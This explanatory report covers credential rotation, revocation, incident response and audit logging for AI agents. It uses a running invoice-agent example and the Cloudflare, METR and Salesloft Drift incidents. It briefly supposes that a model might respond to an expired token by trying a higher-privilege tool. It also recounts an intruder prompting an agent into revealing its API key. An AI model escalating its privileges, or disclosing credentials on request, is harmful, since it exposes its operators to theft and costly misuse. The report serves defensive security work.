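Moving from 90-day to 30-day rotation triples the work. It cuts mean exposure by about five days, or 26%, if the company takes three weeks to notice a theft, but by about 16 minutes if it notices within a day. Scheduled rotation therefore helps companies most when they detect thefts slowly or not at all. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of its guidance on cryptographic keys, calls an undetected compromise the worst form of compromise.

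The formula covers keys that still work when a thief finds them. Rotation also invalidates old, forgotten copies, such as the database password in a two-year-old email in the invoice mailbox. If the IT department had changed that password every 90 days, neither the agent nor a thief could use the emailed copy.

However, exposure time is a poor measure of damage. A thief who stole a one-hour token for the order database and made one query per second could read 90,000 rows in 30 minutes, even if each query were limited to 50 rows. Short-lived tokens therefore still need caps on the number of calls.

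### When the thief can also get the next credential

These figures apply only if the thief cannot obtain the replacement credential. A thief who copied the key from a configuration file and can still read that file can copy the next key too, so the exposure is D however often the company rotates the key.

A refresh token creates a similar problem. Suppose an agent acts with a clerk's stored consent, using one-hour access tokens and a refresh token that lasts 90 days. A stolen access token works for another 30 minutes on average, but a thief who copies the refresh token, and can use it as the agent would, can keep exchanging it for new access tokens. If the company replaces the refresh token every 90 days and takes 21 days to detect the theft, the mean exposure is again 18.6 days, plus whatever time remains on the last access token.

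Authorization servers can make each refresh token work only once and issue a replacement at every renewal. If a thief and the agent both use the same token, the server receives it twice and can cancel access for both. Detection can be slow for a nightly job. If the agent next renews at 02:00, a thief who stole the token at 07:00 could use it for 19 hours before the agent's attempt exposed the theft. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that refresh tokens for non-human use come with compromise detection and device registration, which limits the tokens to machines the company has listed.

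Control of the agent's machine is worse still. A thief who can run code there as the invoice agent can get a new identity from the SPIRE helper on every request, just as the real program does, so a one-hour lifetime gives no protection until the company notices and cuts the machine off. A thief with the authorization server's signing key would not even need the machine. Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that such a key gives attackers "virtually unfettered access to connected systems".

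### Rotating a key without stopping a scheduled job

A person who changes a password knows about it the next time they sign in. An unattended job finds out at 02:00, when nobody is there to correct its configuration. The usual solution is to let the old and new keys overlap. For the invoice agent's model API key, the rotation could go as follows:

1. **Create.** On 4 March, an administrator creates a second key with the same permissions and spending limit. Both keys now work.
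2. **Distribute.** She puts the new key in the vault, from which the agent fetches it at the start of each run. She does this during the day, because a run already in progress would continue with the old key.
3. **Confirm.** On the morning of 5 March, she checks the provider's log. The night's calls should all have used the new key, and nothing should have used the old one.
4. **Disable.** She turns the old key off but does not delete it.
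5. **Wait.** She leaves it disabled through a full cycle of every job that might use it. If a job fails, she can turn the key back on while somebody fixes the job.
6. **Delete.** Once the cycle has passed without failures, she deletes the old key.

Some services allow only one key at a time or cannot disable a key reversibly. The company then has to rotate the key between runs and start a test run straight afterwards.

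A failure at step 3 can cause an outage. In March 2025, engineers at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare rotated the credentials that its R2 storage service used to reach the underlying storage. They kept the old credentials working during the changeover, but omitted one setting from the commands that installed the new ones. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the new credentials therefore went to a development copy of the service. When the team deleted the old credentials, the production service could no longer authenticate. For 1 hour and 7 minutes, all writes to R2 failed, along with about 35% of reads. After the faulty installation, the team had at most 79 minutes to discover the mistake before the failures began, and they could have done so only by checking which credentials production was using.

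A short wait before deleting an old key can miss a job that runs monthly. Suppose the invoice agent also checks suppliers' statements at 03:00 on the first of each month, and a developer once pasted a second copy of the key into that job's configuration. If the administrator deletes the old key on 12 March, after a week without complaints, the job will fail on 1 April and the key can't be restored. A one-week wait that starts on a random date includes the first of the month only about 23% of the time, so most rotations would miss this job. Waiting until 2 April would reveal the second copy before the key was deleted. For a job that runs once a year, searching the company's code and configuration for copies of the key is more practical than waiting.

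Disabling the old key before the wait also limits exposure. If the administrator rotated keys every 30 days but left each old key active for another 30, every key would work for 60 days. With detection after 21 days, mean exposure would rise from 13.7 days to 17.3, not much better than with 90-day rotation.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend automating the rotation of signing keys and starting it before the old key expires, so that services accept both keys for a while. The authorization server should publish the new public key before it signs anything with the new private key, and keep the old public key available until the last token signed with the old private key expires, which takes an hour if tokens last an hour. They also suggest monitoring for references to retired keys. For the invoice company's API keys, an attempt to use a disabled key would point to either a job that someone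 forgot to update or a stolen key.

### Runs that outlast their tokens

If an agent starts a run at 02:00 with a one-hour token, the token expires at 03:00, when the agent may still have 200 invoices to process. If the agent acts on its own authority, its software can authenticate again with its workload identity and request another token, without needing a refresh token. If the agent acts on a clerk's stored consent, the software uses a refresh token to get a new one.

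The software should renew early, perhaps at 02:45, so it can retry if the authorization server is briefly unavailable. This dependence on the server is a drawback of short-lived tokens. A two-hour outage would stop the invoice run, whereas a static key would keep working.

If the payment queue rejects a call because the token has expired, the software can get a new token and repeat the call. If the connection drops without a reply, the queue may already have accepted the proposal, so repeating the call could lead to a duplicate payment. The company can avoid this by attaching the invoice number to each proposal and having the queue ignore repeats. The software should handle both cases without involving the model, which might respond to an expired token or other temporary fault by trying a tool with higher privileges.

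Each renewal also gives the company a chance to stop the agent. The authorization server can check that the sponsor's mandate is still valid and that the scheduler still lists the run as active, and refuse any renewal after 06:00. As Galluzzo and Regenscheid point out, this lets a provider cut off access without making every access token revocable. If the server renews tokens automatically with no checks, a one-hour token gives the agent permanent access in practice.

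Access can continue after a credential expires. Many databases check a credential only when a program connects, so a connection the agent opened at 02:05 could stay open after its token expired at 03:00. The company should also set a maximum connection time in the database.

### Sender-constrained tokens

A sender-constrained token requires the program to prove, with each call or connection, that it holds a particular private key. NIST names Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) as a protocol that can prevent many kinds of token theft from succeeding.

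With DPoP, the agent's software creates a key pair at the start of the run. When it requests a token, it sends a short statement signed with the private key. The authorization server adds a fingerprint of the public key to the token:

```json
{
  "sub": "spiffe://company.example/prod/invoice-agent",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "scope": "proposals:create",
  "cnf": {"jkt": "fingerprint of the agent's public key"}
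}
```

For each call, the software signs a new statement that contains the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The payment queue checks the signature, the fingerprint and these details. A thief who found the token in a log could not produce a valid statement. If the thief had also copied a statement, they could try to reuse it for the same type of request to the same address, but a queue that stores recent unique numbers would reject it. The statement does not cover the body of the request, such as the amount of a payment, so the connection still needs encryption.

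Mutual TLS achieves a similar result through the encrypted connection, where both sides present certificates. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the agent's certificate in the token, and the payment queue compares it with the certificate on the connection. This suits a company that already uses SPIRE certificates, but the agent needs a new token each time SPIRE renews its certificate. A proxy that ends the encrypted connection also complicates mutual TLS. DPoP handles proxies more easily because its proof travels inside the request.

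Neither method helps if the thief controls the agent's machine and can use the private key there. They also don't stop harmful calls caused by prompt injection, because the agent makes those calls with its own key.

### What the standards require

Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft recommends that access tokens last no more than one hour, and suggests single-use tokens for high-risk applications. Organisations can adjust these lifetimes if they have other protections, such as revocation or sender-constrained tokens. A service account cannot sign in again as a person would, so the draft proposes basing its access partly on context, including whether the request comes from a registered machine on an approved network.

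The draft's limits for signing keys depend on how many customers a stolen key would affect. It recommends at most 30 days for a cloud provider's key that covers several customers, three months for a key that serves one customer, and a year for an on-premises system. NIST asked reviewers for comments on token and key lifetimes, so these figures may change in later versions.

NIST's key-management guidance covers cryptographic keys, so it applies directly to the private key behind an agent's certificate and only by analogy to a vendor's API key. NIST recommends limiting how long a key is in use, because this limits how much information a thief could expose with it. It also recommends using different keys for different purposes, destroying keys as soon as nobody needs them, and keeping an inventory of where each one is. Without such an inventory, the administrator in the example might not know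 about the monthly job's copy.

PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment card data, has a rule that passwords be changed every 90 days. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, says the rule covers user access where a password is the only means of authentication, so it does not apply to every machine credential. Even where it applies, an organisation can continuously analyse the security of its accounts instead. The rule's stated aim, as reproduced by WithPCI, is that an undetected stolen password "cannot be used indefinitely".

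PCI DSS sets no fixed period for changing the passwords of application and system accounts. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 8.6.3* explains that an organisation must change them as often as its own risk analysis requires, and whenever it suspects or confirms a compromise. It should consider how securely it stores the passwords, how many people can access them, how often staff leave, and whether anyone can log in interactively. A password in a vault that three people can open could therefore be kept longer than one in a file that the whole finance department can read.

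### Whether calendar rotation helps

Few companies rotate most of their machine credentials even every 90 days. In the best-known survey on the subject, 8% of organisations rotated more than three-quarters of their non-human credentials that often, according to the publisher's own account, SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* made the result look worse by reporting, from the answers of more than 500 security professionals, that 92% of organisations "fail to rotate machine credentials on a 90-day cycle". That 92% would include a company that rotated 70% of its keys each quarter.

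SANS describes the 92% as failing to rotate "the majority" of these credentials, which does not fit its other figures. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) puts the share of organisations that rotate fewer than half at 59%, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that another 15% do not know their rate. Even if all of that 15% rotated fewer than half, the total would be 74%. The 59% is the better guide to how many organisations neglect rotation. About 85% of respondents were in the United States. The question covered all kinds of machine credentials, so the survey gives no separate figure for AI agents.

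According to SANS, when organizations delay rotation, it is often because they fear breaking service accounts. Cloudflare's outage makes that fear understandable, but leaving keys in place is also risky. Microsoft paused rotating some signing keys after an outage, and this contributed to a 2023 breach in which attackers forged tokens with an old key.

Rotating random keys generated by software avoids the problem that has put regular password changes out of favour for people, who tend to choose weak variations on the old password. The PCI Security Standards Council also says that using NIST's password guidance to justify dropping periodic changes, without adding other protections, meets the intent of neither that guidance nor PCI DSS.

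The stronger criticism is that a thief can do most of the damage within hours, long before a quarterly rotation. This is a good reason to prefer short-lived tokens where services accept them, but it does not justify keeping a static key for years. Regular rotation also gives staff practice for an emergency replacement and reveals forgotten copies of a key while there is time to deal with them.

Five months after its outage, Cloudflare suffered a breach through a third-party integration with Salesforce, the customer-management service. Cloudflare then issued new secrets for its integrations and began rotating them every week. Under the formula, weekly rotation reduces average exposure to 3.5 days when detection takes three weeks, but rotating that often requires reliable automation.

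If the invoice company's other four services accept one-hour tokens, the model API key is the only agent key that still needs scheduled rotation. The company could rotate it weekly, as long as the monthly statement job also fetches the current key from the vault instead of keeping its own copy.

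## Revoking and replacing credentials after a suspected compromise

If a thief copies the model API key, the company must revoke it immediately, even if that leaves the invoice agent without a key at 02:00. The scheduled weekend rotation protects jobs by keeping the old key valid for a while after the new one is issued, but after a theft, that overlap would give the thief more time to use the old key.

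An administrator can also safely overwrite the old configuration during a routine rotation, but after a theft it may be the only evidence of what the thief did. The thief may already have used the key to create another way in, which would stay open after the key is replaced.

### The METR theft of March 2026

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has published an account of such a theft (METR, 2026). One of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal server rented from AWS and deliberately put the dashboard that controlled them on the public internet, behind a Google sign-in. AI had written much of the dashboard's code, and a flaw in it silently switched off the sign-in. For several days, anyone who found the address could use the agents.

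METR suspects that the intruder searched public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models or agents. The intruder then prompted one of the agents into revealing its API key, and also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the server, to be able to return. Use of the stolen API key consumed about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks, which the model developer had given METR for free.

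METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its evaluations use enormous amounts of text and produce many odd errors, so staff had grown used to both. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone when requests were hitting the provider's limits. The credits were free, so METR had no budget to exceed, and it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

Once METR staff realised that the extra usage did not belong to an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server. They revoked all the researcher's access, stopped and copied the server, replaced every credential on it, copied and wiped the researcher's laptop, and alerted the AI company concerned. Calif, an outside security firm, made its own assessment and confirmed METR's finding that the intruder had compromised nothing beyond the one key. The damage was limited because the key gave access only to publicly available models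 and the researcher had no access to sensitive data.

METR then tightened its rules on putting credentials on machines it does not control, and set up a security review for applications that researchers want to make public. It reduced meaningless alerts and added spending alerts to keys where it could. More recently, it has shortened the lifetime of its credentials, narrowed some permissions and begun to monitor keys for unusual use.

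If a proxy had held the key, the agent could not have revealed it. But the intruder could still have used the SSH key to send requests through the proxy from the server until METR shut the server down.

### The order of an emergency response

Suppose that at 14:05 on Friday 20 November the order database logs a query from the invoice agent, which should not start until 02:00. The company could respond in this order:

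1. Pause the workflow and block new tokens. An administrator turns off the schedule, stops the authorization server, SPIRE and AWS from issuing anything more to the agent, and disables its model API key. Otherwise, an intruder who loses one session can simply start another.
2. Preserve the machine and the logs. She cuts the machine off from the network but leaves it running until somebody has copied its memory and disk. She also copies the agent's own records and the logs of the five services to a place the agent's account cannot reach. The later steps will overwrite some of this evidence.
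3. End the sessions already issued. This includes any open database connections.
4. Replace every secret that the workflow could read, whether or not it ever used them. For the invoice agent, that includes the database password in the two-year-old email. This has to wait until the intruder is out, and she should do it from a clean machine, or the intruder could copy the new secrets too.
5. Search for added keys, accounts and consents. A consent that the intruder gave to an outside application can survive a password change. She should also compare the agent's standing instructions and saved notes with an earlier copy, because an intruder who altered those may not need a key at all. The search can take days, so it follows the replacement of secrets already known to be exposed. If it turns up another way in, she has to replace whatever that reached again.
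6. Confirm that the old credentials fail. She tries each one, including the old session tokens, against the service that used to accept it.
7. Restart with reduced scope. For the first few nights the agent could match invoices but leave a clerk to post the proposals.

When an intruder is still reading data, steps 2 and 3 are both urgent. Two people can do them at the same time, but if only one is available, ending the sessions matters more. METR stopped its server before copying it. This cut off the intruder's access to the server, but stopping a server normally erases whatever was in memory.

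Restarting services after a shutdown also needs care. In May 2026, after a tip that attackers were targeting it, METR turned off nearly all its public services, including a query tool with a bug that exposed unpublished data. METR switched the tool back on a few days later without noticing the bug, and learned of it from an independent security researcher. It found no sign that the attackers had used the bug.

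### Sessions that outlive a deleted key

Programs often use one credential to obtain another, and deleting the first may leave the second working. When the invoice agent reads old orders from AWS, it exchanges a SPIRE token for temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke these once AWS has issued them. If a thief obtained a one-hour set at 14:05 and the administrator deleted the agent's SPIRE registration at 14:20, the thief could keep reading orders until 15:05. Some temporary AWS credentials last up to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

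AWS does check a session's permissions at every request, however, so the administrator can take those away. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches a rule to the role, much like this one:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": {"aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-11-20T14:20:30Z"}
  }
}
```

The rule denies all actions to any session that began before the stated time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds ahead because the rule takes time to spread through its systems. Sessions that begin later are unaffected, so an attacker who can still get a SPIRE token for the agent can regain access by starting a new session half a minute later, unless the administrator has already changed the role's trust policy to refuse new sessions.

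The rule also ends the current sessions of any other job that shares the role. It has no effect on permanent keys, whose requests carry no issue time, so the administrator must disable those keys separately.

### Passing a revocation to other services

The payment queue can check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the authorization server. This makes the checks fast, but the queue may keep accepting a token after the server has revoked it. A vendor that hosts the supplier register is even less likely to know about the revocation.

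The Shared Signals Framework is an OpenID standard for sending information about security events between services. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) defines the messages about sessions and credentials for "human or robotic users" (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025). Both standards were approved on 2 September 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page.

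The company's authorization server could send the register's vendor a signed message like this, shortened here:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://register.vendor.example",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "iss_sub",
    "iss": "https://login.company.example",
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/prod/invoice-agent"
  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1795184400,
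      "reason_admin": {"en": "Credential used outside any run"}
    }
  }
}
```

The "sub_id" field identifies the agent, and the timestamp is 14:20 UTC on 20 November. The vendor checks the signature, finds the agent's sessions and ends them. Other messages report that somebody has changed or revoked a credential, or that an account's risk has risen from low to high.

The sender can push messages immediately, or the receiver can collect them. A receiver that collects them every five minutes could give a thief up to five more minutes of access. The receiver also decides how to respond. SGNL, a company whose staff helped write CAEP, gives the example of a changed password, after which one service might require a new sign-in while another lets the user keep using some functions.

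CAEP still doesn't fit agents very well. Its list of credential types includes passwords, PINs and certificates but not API keys or OAuth tokens, though a sender and receiver may agree on other types. A company also has to set up the connection with each service before an emergency. To make that easier, the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) lists the minimum features products need to exchange these messages.

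### The Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift access customers' accounts at Salesforce and other services. Anyone who stole the tokens could access those accounts without breaking into them.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired. Between March and June 2025, an intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on AWS and took customers' tokens. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or the AWS systems.

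The thefts of customer data lasted from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google and Mandiant. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The intruder exported large amounts of Salesforce data and searched it for AWS keys, passwords and other credentials that might open further systems.

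Cloudflare was one of the victims. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of its support tickets in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Customers had pasted secrets into some of those tickets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens there and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

Revocation took several rounds. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This ended the known thefts, but Cloudflare's data had been stolen three days earlier, and Cloudflare learned of the problem only on 23 August.

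Salesloft's first notice also asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce straight away. Each new connection would have given Drift a new token before investigators knew how the intruder had got the old ones. Salesloft had skipped from step 3 to step 7 of the sequence above. No public account suggests that the intruder stole the new tokens.

The same notice told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. Larsen and colleagues corrected this on 28 August, reporting that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email product to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the integration. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) records that Salesforce disabled Drift's connection at 04:09 UTC on 28 August, and later every other Salesloft connection.

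Salesloft took all of Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. It replaced the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves in each outside service, because Salesloft couldn't do it for them. Mandiant's final summary dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so the intruder may still have had some access for two weeks after the first revocation, though the summary doesn't describe what happened then.

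METR could act alone once it understood what was happening, because the key, the account and the staff were all its own. Drift's customers depended on Salesloft, Salesforce and Google to notice the theft, cancel the tokens and tell them. One advantage of that dependence was that a single action by the vendor could cut off hundreds of stolen tokens.

Better behaviour by the language model would have prevented only the theft of the METR agent's key, which the agent gave away when asked. In the Drift case, the intruder took the tokens from the systems behind the chat agent and didn't need to trick the agent itself.

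### What counts as suspicion

An unfamiliar API call from an invoice-processing agent may be legitimate, so alerts work best when they detect changes in things that should stay the same however the model does the task.

The clearest test is whether a run was in progress when the key was used. The company can compare the scheduler's list of runs with each service's log and treat any call between runs as suspect. A similar comparison eventually exposed the METR theft, when staff realised that the usage matched no evaluation. Automating this comparison requires a separate key for each workflow, because if thirty researchers share one key, somebody's work will nearly always be in progress.

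The invoice agent always runs on the same machine, so an unfamiliar network address is another good sign of compromise. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that someone tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account, but the attempts failed because they came from an unauthorised address. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't restrict addresses this way because the work is manual and needs help from every vendor involved.

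An intruder who worked from the invoice agent's own machine and waited until 02:00 would pass both checks. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who ran AI agents from a victim's own cloud systems, so their requests came from legitimate addresses. The operation took less than six hours to plan, build and carry out, and it compromised thousands of credentials belonging to others.

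The company then has to look at what the agent does, and unusual kinds of operation are better evidence of a compromise than an unusual order of calls. The intruder in Cloudflare's Salesforce account listed every type of record, counted the customers and users, and looked up the request limit. A chat agent that passes on visitors' questions has little reason to do any of that. For the invoice agent, a request to list every table in the order database, or several refused calls in a row, would justify an alarm.

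A jump in spending is a good sign of compromise when the workload is steady. The invoice agent costs €20 a night, so even one day of usage like the METR thief's would stand out. METR's own spending varied so much that a simple threshold might have triggered an alert during every large evaluation.

### Automatic shut-off and its cost

The copying at Cloudflare took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, and few companies could wake someone and get them signed in that quickly. AWS's *Revoke user access*, a procedure for people's accounts, assumes that the administrator has already prepared a rule that denies all access, and recommends automating the steps.

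Shutting off access also does harm, especially when it proves unnecessary. When Salesforce cut off all of Salesloft's products on 28 August, Salesloft had found no malicious activity in any connection except Drift's. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) shows that the cut lasted ten days, until 7 September. During that time, sales staff could not import records from Salesforce or see their deals and forecasts, and changes made in one system did not reach the other. Salesloft then had to help each customer reconcile its data before restoring the connection. The precaution was still reasonable, because Salesforce could not have known on the first day that the other products were clean.

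Whether to stop an agent automatically depends on how likely the alarm is to be right and what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss that an immediate stop would prevent, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + L).

If a needless stop of the invoice run costs €500 in staff time and late payments, and a real intruder could cause a loss of €20,000 before anyone woke up, the company should stop the run when the chance of a real intrusion is above 2.4%. For an agent that takes orders in an online shop, a needless stop might lose €50,000 in sales. With the same €20,000 at risk, the threshold would be 71%.

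Even with a good alarm, the chance that an alert is real may be well below 71%. Suppose an intruder controls one run in 1,000, and the alarm goes off in 90% of those runs and in 1% of normal ones. Only about 8% of alarms would then be real, which is still enough to justify stopping the invoice agent. For the shop, the company should call a person, or limit the agent to small orders until someone has investigated.

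The number of false alarms also depends on the number of runs. With one run a night, a 1% error rate produces three or four false alarms a year. If the company instead started a run for each of its 400 nightly emails, it would get about four false alarms a night, and staff would soon ignore them.

An attacker could also trigger a shutdown on purpose. If any use of the agent's token from an unfamiliar address stopped the whole workflow, someone with an expired token could halt the invoice run at will. The company should therefore refuse such a call and alert someone, but stop the real run only if the token is still valid. Okta's address restrictions worked this way, and its Drift connection stayed secure without an emergency shutdown.

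## What an audit record must contain

An investigation can begin without an alarm or a stolen credential. Suppose the invoice company's warehouse reports on Tuesday 24 November that only half of order 7802 has arrived, although the company paid the supplier the full €4,800 the previous Thursday. The agent proposed the payment at 02:31 that Thursday, and a clerk approved it at 09:12. Somebody now has to find out why the agent proposed paying twice what the company owed.

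An investigator needs most of the facts that Surapani and colleagues propose checking before each tool call, such as the chain of authority and the delegated scope. She also needs to know which instructions and model the agent was using, and what else it did around the same time.

### From questions to log fields

The company can work out which fields to log by starting from her questions:

| Question | Fields that answer it |
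|---|---|
| **What changed?** | Time, service, operation, record affected, values before and after, and whether the service accepted the request |
| **Which run did it?** | Run identifier, call number, agent's name, environment, and what started the run |
| **On whose authority?** | Subject and any actors in the token, sponsor, mandate number, scope and token identifier |
| **Under which instructions and model?** | Versions of the software, instructions and tool list, and the exact model that replied |
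| **What had the agent read?** | Identifier, source and hash of each document or tool result sent to the model |
| **What did policy decide?** | Decision, policy version, and the outcome of each rule |
| **What else did the run touch?** | The same run identifier on every other call, including reads and refusals |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. If anyone alters the text, its hash no longer matches.

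Developers can easily overlook some of these fields. If the supplier register logs only that somebody edited a record, staff cannot tell which bank account to restore. A model's name can also be too vague, because a company may request a model by a general name and get a reply from a dated version. The investigator needs the dated version to repeat the test.

The policy version matters because agents can follow an outdated rule for a long time. In the credit-application system that Guda and colleagues describe, the document store still contained a superseded policy, so the agents kept asking customers for extra verification that was no longer needed. Internal auditors found the fault, which no security test had revealed. If each record includes the policy version, a company can list every decision made under the old rule.

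### Four sources of evidence

No single system holds all these fields. The evidence comes from the identity provider, the agent's runtime, the tool gateway and the target service.

The identity provider, which here includes the authorization server, logs who authenticated, which token it issued, and the token's scope and mandate. It does not record what the agent did with the token. The invoice agent makes about 600 calls an hour, so one hourly token could account for about 600 entries in other logs.

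The log kept by the runtime, the agent's own software, is the best evidence of what the model had read. The gateway can list every result it passed to the agent, but the runtime may shorten or drop earlier messages before its next request to the model. But the runtime can't record calls that a thief makes from another machine with a stolen credential, and if a connection drops, its log may not show whether the payment queue accepted a proposal. When a vendor hosts the agent, the company gets only the runtime records that the vendor provides.

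The tool gateway logs each call's arguments and the policy decision, including for refused calls, which never reach the service. It does not record calls that bypass it, or changes a clerk makes to a proposal's amount before approving it.

The target service, in this case the payment queue, has the best evidence of what changed, whether an agent or a person changed it. But its log cannot show what led the agent to make the request.

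### Joining the records

The scheduler gives each run an identifier, such as "run-20261119-0200", and the runtime and gateway attach it to everything they log. The authorization server includes the identifier in each token it issues for the run and signs the token, so the agent cannot substitute another run's identifier without invalidating the signature.

Signed tokens can also carry a unique identifier in the "jti" (JWT ID) field. The payment queue should log this identifier and never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log might be able to use the token. The investigator looks up the identifier in the authorization server's log to find the run and the mandate. If the gateway requests a separate token for each proposal, she can also use the identifier to find the specific policy decision. If the agent uses hourly tokens instead, the records also need a call number.

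If a service drops the run identifier but keeps the token identifier, an investigator needs one extra lookup to identify the run. If it drops both, she has to match entries by time and content. Suppose 30 runs overlap, each makes a call every six seconds, and the clocks of the two systems may differ by up to a second in either direction. About ten calls could then match any given entry by time, and several of them might be lookups of the same supplier, which would be hard to tell apart by content.

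Guda and colleagues' production system logged its agents' tool calls, but nobody could connect them to the credit decisions they had influenced. The team then gave every applicant's case an identifier from which an auditor could reconstruct the whole decision. They also had to log the messages between agents, because one agent retrieved documents, another interpreted them and a third combined the results.

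### A complete record

This is the record for the payment proposal at 02:31, with shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-19T02:31:07Z",
  "change": {
    "service": "payment-queue",
    "operation": "create_proposal",
    "object": "proposal-88214",
    "before": null,
    "after": {
      "supplier": "2047", "invoice": "5530", "order": "7802",
      "amount": "4800.00", "currency": "EUR"
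    },
    "result": "accepted"
  },
  "run": {
    "id": "run-20261119-0200",
    "call": 312,
    "agent": "spiffe://company.example/prod/invoice-agent",
    "environment": "production",
    "trigger": "schedule"
  },
  "authority": {
    "subject": "spiffe://company.example/prod/invoice-agent",
    "actors": [],
    "sponsor": "head-of-accounts-payable",
    "mandate": "AP-2026-07",
    "scope": "proposals:create",
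    "token_id": "tok-5f21c8"
  },
  "configuration": {
    "software": "3.4",
    "instructions": "sha256:9c1e",
    "tools": "sha256:40b7",
    "model_requested": "model-x",
    "model_replied": "model-x-2026-09-30"
  },
  "inputs": [
    {"id": "mail-0287", "source": "external-email", "hash": "sha256:e2d4"},
    {"id": "mail-0291", "source": "external-email", "hash": "sha256:71fa"},
    {"id": "order-7802", "source": "order-database", "hash": "sha256:0b93"},
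    {"id": "supplier-2047", "source": "supplier-register", "hash": "sha256:c65e"}
  ],
  "decision": {
    "result": "allow",
    "policy": "payments-v12",
    "rules": {
      "supplier_registered": true,
      "amount_matches_order": true,
      "within_mandate": true,
      "within_nightly_total": true
    }
  }
}
```

The gateway can write most of this record. It gets the proposal number from the payment queue's reply, and the configuration and list of inputs from the runtime. The list of actors is empty because the agent used its own authority and no other agent was involved. The sponsor appears by job title, so the company must keep old mandates if it wants to know who held the job in November.

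### Tracing the overpayment

With records like this, the investigator can work backwards from the payment:

1. **Payment system.** The payment came from proposal 88214. The queue's log names invoice-agent as its creator and the clerk who approved it, and gives the token identifier.
2. **Token.** The authorization server issued that token for one proposal of €4,800 to supplier 2047, under mandate AP-2026-07 and for the 02:00 run.
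3. **Run.** The scheduler's log confirms that the run started on time. The hash of the instructions matches the version that the technical owner approved on 2 November, so nobody had tampered with them.
4. **Policy decision.** The gateway allowed the proposal because the supplier was registered, the amount matched the order, and the payment was within both limits. No rule compared the amount with the invoice or with the goods received.
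5. **Emails.** The invoice, in message 287, was for €2,400. In message 291, the supplier's sales office wrote that the remaining goods would ship the next day and asked the company to settle the whole order.
6. **Sponsor.** The head of accounts payable had signed the mandate, so she had authorised this type of payment, but she knew nothing about this one.
7. **Other effects.** A search for the run identifier turns up every other proposal from that night. If the agent started each invoice with an empty context, the investigator can concentrate on those from supplier 2047. If it kept one long context, message 291 could have influenced every later proposal.

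The record shows that the model received the second email before it proposed the full amount, but not that the email caused the mistake. To test this, the investigator could process the invoice ten times in the test system with message 291 and ten times without it. One run of each would be weak evidence because a model's output can vary between runs. The test depends on the provider still offering the same version of the model.

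The company now knows enough to ask the supplier for a credit note and to add a rule that checks goods received. It should also look at the clerk's approval, since she may have seen only that the amount matched the order.

### The same trace with a shared account

Suppose the agent runs under "batch-jobs", an account it shares with the backups and the nightly sales report, and posts directly to the payment queue with a static key.

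The queue's log shows that the batch-jobs account created proposal 88214 at 02:31:07. There is no token identifier because the authorization server never issued a token. The scheduler lists three jobs in progress at that time, all using the same key. Independent records can therefore identify the account, but not which job created the proposal.

If the runtime logged a proposal for invoice 5530 one second earlier, the investigator would reasonably suspect the agent. But an employee or thief with the key could have created an identical entry. The investigator also has no policy decision or mandate to examine, and the account's owner in the IT department may never have heard of the supplier.

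Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a survey in which 43% of organisations used a shared or generic service account for agents, 36% gave an agent its own identity, and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. Some organisations did more than one of these.

### How many companies can trace their agents

In an online survey of 285 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, only 28% said they could reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system across all environments". This is the most widely quoted figure on tracing. The Alliance ran the survey in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity software for agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

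Strata Identity describes the same 28% as those who can trace actions to a "human sponsor". The condition in the Alliance's summary is looser, because a company that could trace a payment only to its scheduler might also answer yes. If respondents understood the question in this looser sense, fewer than 28% may be able to name a person. However, a company that can trace everything in production but not in its test system would have to answer no.

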